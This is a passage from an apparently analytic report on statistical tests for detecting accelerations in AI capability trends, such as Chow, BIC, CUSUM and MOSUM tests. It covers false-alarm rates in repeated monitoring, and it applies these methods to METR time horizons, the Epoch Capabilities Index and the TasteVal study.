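| Chow test at a date fixed in advance, 5% level | 3.8 | 37% |
| BIC, counting the date as a parameter | 4.2 | 39% |
| Sup-F, Andrews's 5% value | 5.9 | 47% |
| Sup-F, Andrews's 1% value | 7.8 | 55% |

In a series this short, the BIC is hardly stricter than a test at a date fixed in advance, even though the analyst has searched for the date. If the analyst doesn't count the date as a parameter, the BIC requires an F of only 2.6. The BIC becomes stricter as the series grows, requiring an F of about 7.1 at 100 points when the date is counted. Its main advantage over the Chow test is that it can compare two lines with a smooth curve.

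### Testing again as data arrive

These tests assume that the analyst examines a finished series once. Anyone who tracks AI progress will want to repeat the test after each new model. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England paper, explains that a 5% test limits false alarms to one in 20 only if it is done once. With m independent looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

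1 − 0.95^m

which is 23% for five looks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that repeating a one-time test indefinitely will signal a nonexistent break with probability one.

Overlapping rolling windows share data, so their slopes are correlated. For windows of eight evenly spaced models, the slopes of consecutive windows have a correlation of 0.63. Suppose the analyst knows the old growth rate and the residual scatter, and raises an alarm whenever a window's slope differs from the old rate at the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 8.7% for two consecutive windows, compared with 9.75% for two windows that share no models. Over 33 successive windows, the chance is between 23% and 82%. The lower figure counts only five windows that share no models with each other, and the upper figure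 treats all 33 as independent.

The overlap also makes alarms cluster, since one lucky score can raise the slope in several consecutive windows. The slopes of windows six models apart have a correlation of −0.42, because the two models they share are the newest in one window and the oldest in the other.

Some statistical tests track a series over time while keeping the overall false-alarm rate fixed. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test predicts each new point from a line fitted to all the earlier ones. It divides each prediction error by its expected size and adds up the results. If the trend is stable, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. After an acceleration, new points tend to lie above their predictions and the sum drifts upward. The test signals a break if the sum crosses a boundary that widens over time.

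In a series of 17 models, the usual 5% boundary for the sum of prediction errors is 11 times the typical error at the last model. If each of the last seven models exceeded its prediction by one typical error, the sum would reach only about seven typical errors, and the test would usually miss the change. If each exceeded its prediction by two, the sum would cross the boundary at the sixth of those models.

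A moving-sum (MOSUM) test adds up only a fixed number of recent errors, so a long calm period cannot dilute a recent change. Chu, Hornik and Kuan (1995) developed this test and a version that uses coefficient estimates instead of errors. The second version compares the coefficients in each rolling window with those from the whole series, and declares a break if the largest difference would be improbable without one. This gives rolling-window fits an explicit rule for how much variation is normal. However, Zeileis and colleagues state the theory under conditions that exclude trending data, so an analyst fitting growth trends should simulate the threshold for declaring a break, using the actual release dates.

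All of these can be applied to a finished series. For live monitoring, Chu and colleagues first fit the relationship over a history period in which it was stable. They then compare new data with that fit, using a boundary that widens so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at a level the analyst must set in advance, however long the monitoring lasts. If the history period already contains a break, the baseline is wrong.

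Zeileis and colleagues illustrate monitoring with monthly data on US income and consumer spending, using 1969 to 1971 as the history period. A moving window as long as the history period signaled a break in October 1973, and a window half as long signaled it two months earlier. In simulations by Chu and colleagues, how soon a break was detected depended on its size, the amount of noise, and how long after the start of monitoring it occurred. If analysts know when monitoring will stop, they can use a boundary designed for that period, as in the fixed-endpoint test described in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* (2020).

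Controlling false alarms need not delay detection by much. Raising the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.86 is enough to keep the total false-alarm rate over twelve looks to at most 5%. Suppose the doubling time changes from seven months to four, and the analyst uses a window of twelve models with one release every 52 days. On average, the slope would cross the lower threshold at the sixth model after the break and the higher one at the seventh. The higher threshold delays detection by only 52 days, but detection takes most of a year with either threshold, even if the analyst knows the old growth rate and the scatter exactly.

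The conclusion of a break test can also reverse when statisticians revise old data. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* examined whether the trend in labour productivity had slowed since 1990, and found that test results varied considerably from year to year with data revisions and new observations.

### The TasteVal break

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) apply a search of this kind to AI models' skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Each model directs research on eight machine-learning tasks while a separate, fixed AI agent writes and runs the code. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs, so a model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much as the expert.

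Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the trend to 17 of the 20 models in the main experiment, those that were at the frontier when they came out. A single exponential accounted for 82% of the variance in the logarithm of the multiplier (R² = 0.82). They then calculated F at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest value was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and fitting two separate lines split at that date raised R² to 0.96. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0), so the second slope was 4.7 times the first.

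To allow for the search, they generated 3,000 artificial series by resampling the residuals around the single line, and repeated the full search on each. The p-value was below 0.001, so fewer than three of the 3,000 series gave an F of 26.5 or more. The search alone can't explain an F that large, which is strong evidence against a single line with independent errors.

The p-value is too small if the errors are correlated, because resampling residuals one at a time removes any correlation between neighbours. The mix of developers also changed. OpenAI made five of the six models before the break and five of the eleven from GPT-5.2 onward, and Anthropic made the others. This probably doesn't fully explain the break, since OpenAI's models rose from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 1.60 for GPT-6 Astra in under ten months, after rising only from 0.03 to 0.12 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

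Part of the change may be a level jump. Claude Opus 4.5, released 17 days before GPT-5.2, had a multiplier of 0.12, compared with 0.28 for GPT-5.2. But when Jaffe and Sherburn forced the two lines to meet, the later doubling time was still short, with a median of 2.5 months, which makes a pure jump unlikely. Gradual acceleration remains possible, because the residuals around the single line were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as they would be for a smooth curve.

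The date of the break is less certain than the break. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis 1,000 times, resampling the tasks and the runs within each task, and chose the break date again each time. The date fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples, on GPT-5.4 in 20%, and on other nearby releases in most of the rest. Fixing it at GPT-5.2 would have narrowed the interval for the doubling time after the break from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months. When the interval is expressed as a growth rate, allowing for the uncertain date makes it about 70% wider.

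As in the bootstrap by Kwa and colleagues, every sample contains the same models, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about which models are included. Of the choices Jaffe and Sherburn tested, leaving out the two newest models had the largest effect. Without them, 82% of the samples still showed a significant break, compared with at least 91% under every other variation. There are also only eight tasks to resample, and for a simple average of eight values, such an interval contains the true value about 89% of the time.

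Whether a break appears also depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn used the same runs to calculate a performance multiplier, which compares a model's final score with the expert's regardless of how much computing time the model used. The largest F was 7.2, again at GPT-5.2, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.12, so they kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8). With 17 models, the result depends on the choice of test too. An F of 7.2 would have been significant at the 5% level by Andrews's large-sample table, and the BIC would have been about four points better with two lines.

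## What simulations with known breaks show

Researchers can count missed breaks and false alarms with certainty only in simulations, where they insert the breaks themselves. Ho and colleagues, who presented the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, ran the most detailed test of this kind for AI capabilities. They generated artificial benchmark results, some with a sudden acceleration, and measured how soon a simple rule detected it.

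### The artificial benchmark results

The method gives each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In the simulation, capability rises by ΔC a year until the break at time b, and N times as fast afterwards:

C(t) = C₀ + ΔC · t + ε, before the break

C(t) = C₀ + ΔC · b + N · ΔC · (t − b) + ε, after it

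Here ε is normally distributed noise. The printed formula omits ε after the break, which is probably a slip. The pace of about 0.55 units a year comes from the real index. In a typical run, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the pace doubles at the start of 2027. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout.

The simulation scores each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the analysis keeps only scores between 5% and 95%, since models at the floor or ceiling of a benchmark are hard to tell apart. The detection method uses only these scores, so it must estimate the models' capabilities before testing for a break.

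The main text and appendix give different settings, so it is not entirely clear which ones produced each result. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, affecting either a quarter of the models or all of them. The appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times, and its narrow scenario affects a tenth of the models. In the appendix, the number of models also varies from 40 to 120 a year and the number of new benchmarks from 2 to 10.

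### How soon the rule reacts

After estimating capabilities, Ho and colleagues fit a line with a single bend to the frontier models, letting the fit choose the date of the bend. They then divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it and declare an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a threshold. When they ran the same procedure on real data, the ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they used there.

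At baseline noise, with all models accelerating, the rule detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The effect of noise closely matches the standard-error formula, under which eight times the noise requires a window four times as long (8^(2/3) = 4) to give the same error. It is therefore reasonable to use the formula to predict how the rule would perform with other amounts of data.

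The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time. A quadrupling of pace changes the slope three times as much as a doubling, so according to the formula it should take less than half as long to detect. In the simulations it was detected only slightly sooner. This may be because noise triggered many of the early alarms, in which case the size of the real change would matter less.

The runs without any acceleration support this explanation. The rule still declared an acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. In a shorter summary of the work, Ho and colleagues say that a doubling can be reliably detected within two to three months, but do not mention the false alarms.

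### Why quick detection and false alarms go together

A slope ratio doesn't reflect how uncertain the slopes are. Shortly after a possible break, the second slope depends on only a few models, so a single lucky score can double it. The rule treats the resulting ratio the same as one based on fifty models.

The table shows the chance that the later slope comes out at least twice the earlier one when the trend is a steady 0.55 units a year, for a single date chosen in advance and baseline noise of 0.05. It assumes that the old pace is known exactly, that the second line starts where the first ends, and that 20 of 60 models a year reach the frontier, or one every 18 days.

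| Frontier models after the date | Time covered | Baseline noise | Twice the baseline | Four times the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 weeks | 11% | 27% | 38% |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 13 weeks | under 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

If the pace had doubled, every entry would be 50%, because the true ratio would lie exactly on the threshold. The rule can therefore trigger within weeks of a break, but a steady trend also crosses the threshold easily over so short a period. Searching for the break date and repeating the test would raise the overall false-alarm rate above any single entry.

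More data would reduce false alarms, but a threshold of 2 would still miss about half of all doublings, because the estimated ratio would settle near 2 as models accumulated. A threshold of 1.5 would work much better. With five frontier models at baseline noise, it would catch 98% of doublings and raise a false alarm on 2% of steady trends. At four times the noise, it would catch only 70% of doublings and raise a false alarm on 30% of steady trends, and no other threshold between the two slopes would bring the errors down to an acceptable level.

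Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and suggest replacing it with methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing. They based the threshold on the size of change it represents, without first setting an acceptable false-alarm rate. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

### Sparser data and messier breaks

The simulated number of models is realistic for the index, which covers about 200 models, mostly released since 2023. Frontier records are rarer, with about seven a year in Epoch AI's list for reasoning models, compared with 20 in the table. By the standard-error formula, the delay is inversely proportional to the cube root of this number, so the lower rate would lengthen it by about 40%, from 2–3 months to roughly 3–4.

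Noise matters more for time horizons than for the index. A standard deviation of 0.05 on the index equals about one month of progress at 0.55 units a year. The scatter of 0.35 used earlier for METR's horizons equals three and a half months of progress at a doubling time of seven months. With this noise and seven frontier models a year, the simulated delay would grow from two to three months to six to nine months, with the same frequent false alarms.

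The simulated noise is also simpler than real noise, because it is independent from one model to the next. Ho and colleagues ran four tests of whether the residuals in their real data followed a normal distribution, and three showed a significant departure.

In the typical simulation, seven years of steady progress precede the break, so the old slope can be estimated well. Few real series have such a long baseline. An index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code, has only about one year of data from before reasoning models. The index showed no acceleration, but the test had little power to detect one with so little earlier data.

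The simulation also generates scores with the same equation that the method uses to recover capabilities, so it tests whether the method works when its assumptions are true. Real models have uneven abilities, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. If developers started concentrating on skills that many benchmarks measure, the index could accelerate even if progress in other skills did not.

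The simulation's assumption that benchmarks get harder on a fixed schedule, whatever the models can do, may matter even more. Real benchmark designers respond to current models, for example by writing harder problems when old ones become too easy. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, argues that this dependence could have produced a shared measurement artefact behind the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons. The simulation can't test this objection because its benchmarks don't respond to models.

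Finally, the simulated pace changes abruptly, but Ho and colleagues point out that real accelerations may be more continuous. If the pace rose steadily until it had doubled after two years, a line fitted from the start of the change would be only 1.4 times as steep as the old trend. Moving the estimated break later would raise that ratio but leave fewer models for estimating the new slope.

### A detector for "jolts"

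In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) reports far fewer false alarms in a second simulation aimed at AI progress, but this simulation is weaker evidence. Orban generated exponential, S-shaped and accelerating series, smoothed them, and estimated their derivatives. A detector then combined the shape, duration and relative height of peaks to look for "jolts", which Orban defines as periods when the third derivative of capability is positive.

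| Noise | Jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

These results do not include detection delays, so they cannot show whether the detector is faster than the slope-ratio rule. The two rates also add up to exactly 100% at every noise level, which would be an odd coincidence if Orban measured them on separate sets of series.

A more basic problem is the definition of a jolt as a positive third derivative. The third derivative of an ordinary exponential e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever the series is growing, so a positive third derivative can't distinguish a constant doubling time from a shrinking one. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt is not sufficient for doubling times to shrink. Even a perfect jolt detector could therefore flag a series that has no trend break.

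### Delay and false alarms in epidemic surveillance

Epidemiologists have studied detection rules for longer, and they usually report delay and false alarms together. *Decision Support for the Quickest Detection of Critical COVID-19 Phases* (2020) measures the risk of a wrong decision as the inverse of the mean time between false alarms. This is more informative than the percentage of runs with a false alarm, which depends on how long each run lasts. If false alarms came at random, a 38% chance of a false alarm per run would mean one about every two years if runs lasted a year, but one about every six months if they lasted three months.

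Lowering an alarm threshold shortens the detection delay, but by an amount that depends on how common false alarms already are. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* inserted outbreaks into synthetic daily case counts and plotted the average delay against the false-alarm rate. Making false alarms slightly rarer added a lot of delay when they were already rare, but much less when they were common. A rule with as many false alarms as the one Ho and colleagues tested might therefore be made stricter without becoming much slower, although their results do not include the curve needed to check this.

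A better model of the normal pattern can shorten the detection delay without causing more false alarms. In the same simulations, a seasonal forecasting model called SARIMA found outbreaks sooner than EARS, a simpler method that relies on a short recent baseline, at every false-alarm rate below 10%, and its lead was larger at rates below 2%. But SARIMA benefits from seasonal patterns that repeat every year, an advantage it wouldn't have with AI data.

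Choosing between detection methods requires knowing how quickly they find outbreaks as well as how often. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* compared several methods at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Most found a similar share of outbreaks, but the hidden Markov model, which infers switches between an outbreak state and a normal state, took several days longer on average than some of the others.

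Ignoring an existing trend also causes false alarms. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* simulated 16 kinds of artificial signal 100 times each. On some rising signals, one algorithm raised many more false alarms without a trend term than with one, and it was no better at finding outbreaks. The equivalent mistake with AI data would be to assume a constant growth rate when growth has been accelerating gently for years, and then declare a break.

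In *Real-time monitoring of COVID-19 dynamics using automated trend fitting and anomaly detection*, Jombart, Ghozzi and colleagues (2021) left the newest days out of the fit so that a recent break would not affect the trend. Their method fits several models to the older days, keeps the best one, and flags any new day outside that model's 95% prediction interval. With many new days to check, one may easily fall outside the interval by chance, so a sensible alarm would require several flagged days.

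Jombart and colleagues tested the method on simulated 42-day epidemics. They ran 90 simulations for each of three kinds of change in transmission, which occurred on day 34, 35 or 36, and 30 with no change. The method compared favourably with an algorithm that many public health institutions use, and it classified nearly every day as normal when transmission was steady. But they set the threshold to maximise detection within six days in these same simulations, so a user who had to choose it before an outbreak would probably get worse results.

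Even a good method needs enough new data to detect a change. In simulated epidemics resembling SARS, *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS* detected a fall in transmission five days after control measures began. The average estimate took nine days to show that the epidemic was shrinking, and the intervals for the most recent days were wide. *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time* (Parag and Donnelly, 2022) found that a renewed rise is harder to detect than a fall. A rise starts when cases are few and noisy, so detecting it reliably takes about as long as one infection takes to lead to the next, even with perfect reporting. A fall from high case numbers can be visible five to ten times sooner.

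The timing of model releases limits how soon a break in an AI capability series can be detected. With a new record every 52 days, the first two months after a break would contain only one or two models from the new trend, and changing the threshold can't make up for this lack of data.

No single threshold gives alarms that are both early and trustworthy, so some systems use two. *Understanding and monitoring the evolution of the Covid-19 epidemic* (2020) applies a rolling-window fit to daily counts from emergency calls in the Paris area. The method issues a warning when the probability that the epidemic is growing reaches 25%, and an alarm at 75%. The alarm requires stronger evidence because it may lead to action, while a false warning is generally harmless.

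## What public capability series show

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are the two public series long enough to test for a trend break. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. The estimated speedup depends on the window, later revisions to the data and a few uncertain early scores.

### METR's doubling time by window

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting dates, using both its original set of tasks and the enlarged one.

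| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks | Growth rate per year, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 1.29 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 1.94 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.86 |

The fits use only frontier models, 17 with the original task set and 11 with the enlarged set. METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the longest window combines their old values with new values for later models. These three strongly affect the slope because they are much older than the rest, which helps explain why the long-run figure hardly changed.

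With the enlarged tasks, the growth rate since 2024 is 2.2 times the rate since 2019. The actual change of pace would be larger, because the period since 2019 also includes the recent models.

METR gives no confidence interval for its 89-day estimate. With about nine frontier models in the 18-month window and the residual scatter of 0.35 used earlier, the standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 110 days. That range excludes the long-run estimate of 196 days, but Kwa and colleagues singled out 2024 only after seeing the data, so the comparison overstates the evidence for a break.

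Models released after the March 2025 paper are better evidence, because nobody had seen them when the paper suggested an acceleration. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that horizons grew about sixfold in the following nine months. That means a doubling every three and a half months, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have produced only 2.4-fold growth. However, this comparison uses only two endpoints. On the original tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and its lower end is only about twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. The note's author, who also worked on the original paper, thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

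### How two revisions moved the estimates

The January 2026 update changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. To separate the two effects, METR tested five models on the original tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270 minutes. The doubling time calculated from these two models alone shortens from 113 to 102 days, although neither the models nor the tasks had changed. On the enlarged task set, the software change made almost no difference to the three models METR compared.

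METR therefore attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the old and new doubling times describe slightly different quantities. The larger task set made the estimates of individual horizons more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate.

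The March 2026 correction had the opposite effect. According to METR, the mistaken penalty had made the fitted success curves slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Both errors made growth look too fast. If the correction grew steadily from zero for the earliest 2024 models to the full 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, it would lengthen the doubling time since 2024 from 89 to about 93 days. This change is small compared with the interval and leaves the estimate well below 131 days.

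The January figures also predate the eight estimates that METR added to its public tracker between February and May 2026. Those estimates should show whether the faster pace has continued, but the models they cover are the hardest to measure.

### Why the newest horizons cannot settle the slope

METR's tasks take people between one second and just under 30 hours, and few are at the long end. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is at or beyond the edge of the data. The estimate of that length then depends increasingly on the shape of the fitted curve.

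Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that edge, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR tested how much this figure depends on choices in the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | Estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Tasks under 15 minutes all counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Other reasonable curves | down to about 8 hours |
| Public tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
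| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10.5 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | about 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |

In the second row, the model perversely gets a shorter horizon when its record improves. The standard curve assumes that a model almost never fails very easy tasks, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Counting the easy tasks as solved makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

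Leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate the most, but METR doesn't think Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on them, and Anthropic said it had not. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model was unusually good. All these alternative estimates fall within METR's wide interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

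A single choice of this kind can change the recent slope considerably. If we add Claude Opus 4.6 to the four models in the earlier example, with a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time is 109 days (79 to 174) for five models over just under a year. If we instead use its 7.2-hour horizon from private tasks alone, the doubling time is 131 days (92 to 232). Leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon of most other models by only 5% to 10%, so it would not shift the whole line down evenly.

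METR regards measurements above 16 hours from its current tasks as unreliable. It added this warning on 8 May 2026, together with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A reading in that range shows that a model is strong, but we can't use it to tell one growth rate from another. For example, a frontier at 12 hours would reach about 16 hours after three months if it doubled every seven months, and 24 hours if it doubled every three. The current tasks can't reliably separate these two values, even though one growth rate is more than twice the other.

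In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated and said it needed still longer tasks. Adding them would restore the measurement but could also shift the trend again, as the tasks added in January did.

### The April 2024 break in the Epoch index

The Epoch index can keep rising as models master old benchmarks, because Epoch AI adds harder ones. To look for a break, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to their scores. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest sum of squared residuals. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

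| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

These bootstrap intervals are stronger evidence for an acceleration than for its particular size or date. The BIC was 47.0 with the bend and 50.4 without it, a modest improvement, and the model with the bend had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resampled series.

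Ho and colleagues reached nearly the same result with their own version of the index. Their fit also put the break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 narrowly missed their threshold of 2, but a ratio just above 2 would have been no more convincing, because their rule often produced false alarms in simulations. The two results are also not independent, because both use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores.

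If the conversion from index units to time horizons holds on both sides of the break, these slopes correspond to doubling times of 195 and 100 days, close to METR's figures for the long run and for recent models. Some agreement is expected because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's data, but it still shows that the two measures rank and space the models in much the same way.

The data from before 2024 are the weakest part of the evidence. In the table Epoch AI used to find its April 2024 break, GPT-4 has a score of 125.8 with an interval of 114.6 to 132.7. That 18-point range equals more than two years of progress at the pace before the break. Few of the benchmarks in the index are suited to models that old, so small changes in a few results can change those models' scores substantially.

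Progress before the break was also very uneven. On Epoch AI's point estimates, the record rose by 14.6 points in the first 97 days of the series and by 7.2 points in the following year. It then rose by only 0.8 points in the 50 weeks between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The slope of 8.3 points a year averages over these periods, and the fitted acceleration partly reflects the end of that slow period.

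### The index since September 2024

More recent data give a much firmer estimate of the current slope. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6.

The textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 12.8 to 15.6 points a year for the slope through the thirteen reasoning records. The interval is too narrow if neighbouring residuals are correlated, but this slope is estimated from more data than any other recent slope in this section.

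The slope for non-reasoning models is much less certain. It is fitted to only ten models, and GPT-4 has a large influence on it because it came out almost a year before any of the others. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score now runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and moving the score from the bottom of that range to the top would reduce the slope from 8.8 to 4.7 points a year. Leaving GPT-4 out raises the slope to 10.8 (9.7 to 11.8), based on nine models over twelve months. The slope for reasoning models is therefore 2.2 times the slope for non-reasoning models with GPT-4 included, and 1.3 times without it.

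It is unclear whether the window should include GPT-4, because including it brings in the lull of 2023 and excluding it starts the window just as the lull ends. But the comparison shows that non-reasoning models were also improving quickly during 2024, so the arrival of reasoning models cannot explain the whole acceleration.

The public index neither confirms nor rules out a further acceleration in the period when Anthropic's internal measures sped up. The first seven reasoning records, up to October 2025, rose by 12.7 points a year (9.0 to 16.3). The next six, from November 2025 to June 2026, rose by 17.4 points a year (12.8 to 21.9). The difference is 4.7 points a year, and it would have to be at least five to be significant at the 5% level.

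A fit to records also leaves out the time since the latest one. No model released between 9 June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5. By 13 August the fitted line had reached 164.5, two points above the best model. That gap was within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval of 161.2 to 169.9. A long enough period without a new record would be evidence of a slowdown, but a fit to records would show it only after the next record.

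### A change of slope or a level jump

Reasoning models might have raised the index in a single step, after which progress continued at its old pace. Epoch AI's fit doesn't test this possibility, because it forces the lines before and after the bend to meet.

On the same 17 records, a jump fits almost as well as a bend. A model with a steady slope of 8.8 points a year and a jump of 7.3 points at the release of o1 in December 2024 has a BIC of 48.0, compared with 47.0 for the bend, which is a negligible difference. The records available at the end of 2025 were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

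The 2026 data are evidence against a jump without a change in slope. After such a jump, the slope should have returned to about 9 points a year, but reasoning models kept improving at 14 points a year for 21 months. There may have been both a jump and a change in slope. On Epoch AI's two fitted lines, reasoning models were already 4.7 points ahead in September 2024.

METR's time-horizon series shows no jump when reasoning models arrived. On the original tasks, o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the series, had a horizon of 22 minutes in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had reached 19 minutes in June, and its October version reached 30. If reasoning models caused a jump, it was larger in the skills that Epoch AI's benchmarks measure than in METR's software tasks.

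A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong applied the BIC to METR's frontier models. Two lines that meet at a bend scored better than a single line, and this usually remained true across thousands of repeats that each left out a random fifth of the models. In many such samples, the analyst also estimated the date of the bend. The median was April 2024, and half the estimates fell between February and May, though one in twenty was as early as the start of 2023.

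Removing models at random tests whether a few of them drive the result, but errors that the models share remain in every sample. One commenter warned that the position of a bend is often unstable, and another considered the BIC an arbitrary way to weigh the simpler fit against the more complex one. The date of the bend does seem to depend on the details of the analysis. When Epoch AI fitted a bend to METR's horizons, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, about six months later than the date found in the reanalysis.

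A break in April would weaken the case that reasoning models caused the change, because it would have come months before o1-preview and the faster trend would include several non-reasoning models. The analyst still favoured reasoning as the cause, because separate lines for models with and without it had visibly different slopes. Alternatively, developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, before they released models that reason at length. The dates are too uncertain to tell from the series which explanation is right.

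### A possible artefact of both scales

Agreement between METR and Epoch AI would be strong evidence if their errors were unrelated. But a forum critic suspects that both share a measurement artefact, pointing out that the tests changed at about the same time as the models.

The argument about the Epoch index concerns benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onward. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. By the critic's calculation, they also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. Adding them tilts the index toward the skills in which new models improve fastest, which makes overall progress look faster.

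METR's tasks might similarly be divided into two kinds. The shortest are 66 simple software actions that take people up to about a minute, and most of the others are longer projects. A model must get nearly all of a long project's many steps right. If it completes each step with probability p, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.98 makes little difference to a single step, but over 50 steps it raises the chance of success from 8% to 36%. Steady progress on single steps could therefore look like an acceleration once frontier models move from short tasks to long ones. The critic places this transition at an average score of about 25%.

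The seam may have contributed to an earlier change of slope, but it doesn't readily explain one in 2024. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 averaged 36% in March 2023, so the frontier had passed the seam about a year before the estimated break. The average score rose to 48% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 75% with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a rise of about 9 percentage points a year before June 2024 and 19 afterward.

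*How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' time horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, in the middle of METR's range, where the original set had only 14 tasks. The topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, areas where developers were already trying to improve their models. Solving one or two more of these tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Fast growth in 2025 might therefore reflect targeted training more than general ability, even if no developer was trying to influence METR's results.

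The same post argues that exponential growth follows almost automatically from METR's S-shaped curve. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that very different curves produce the same exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths that are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and average model scores that rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated the horizons without assuming any overall curve and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The post's author then came to think the choice of curve did not matter.

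This reply answers the objection to the curve, but not the deeper objection that neither METR's time horizon nor the Epoch index has a natural scale. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six or seven percentage points of average score, so the same progress looks exponential in hours and roughly linear in scores. The Epoch index's units depend on the assumed shape of the curve that links capability to benchmark scores. Another shape could fit the data about as well but stretch some parts of the scale more than others. The critic concludes that the index can rank models, but that equal distances on it need not represent equal gains in capability.

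The objection is weaker for a sudden break than for a gradual one. Suppose capability on one scale is y(t), and another scale replaces it with f(y), where f is smooth and always increasing. The slope on the new scale is

f′(y) · y′(t)

Rescaling a capability measure y with a smooth function f multiplies its slope by f′(y). At a sudden break, y has the same value just before and just after, so f′(y) cancels out of the ratio of the two slopes. If the slope suddenly doubles on one scale, it therefore doubles on every smooth rescaling of it. Rescaling can remove gradual acceleration, however, because a suitable f can turn almost any smoothly rising curve into a straight line.

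The protection is limited in practice. Analysts measure the two slopes over years, which is long enough for f′(y) to change considerably. Switching between two kinds of test is also not a smooth rescaling, so it can create a sudden break by itself. With 17 records in four years, a sharp bend is hard to distinguish from a gradual curve.

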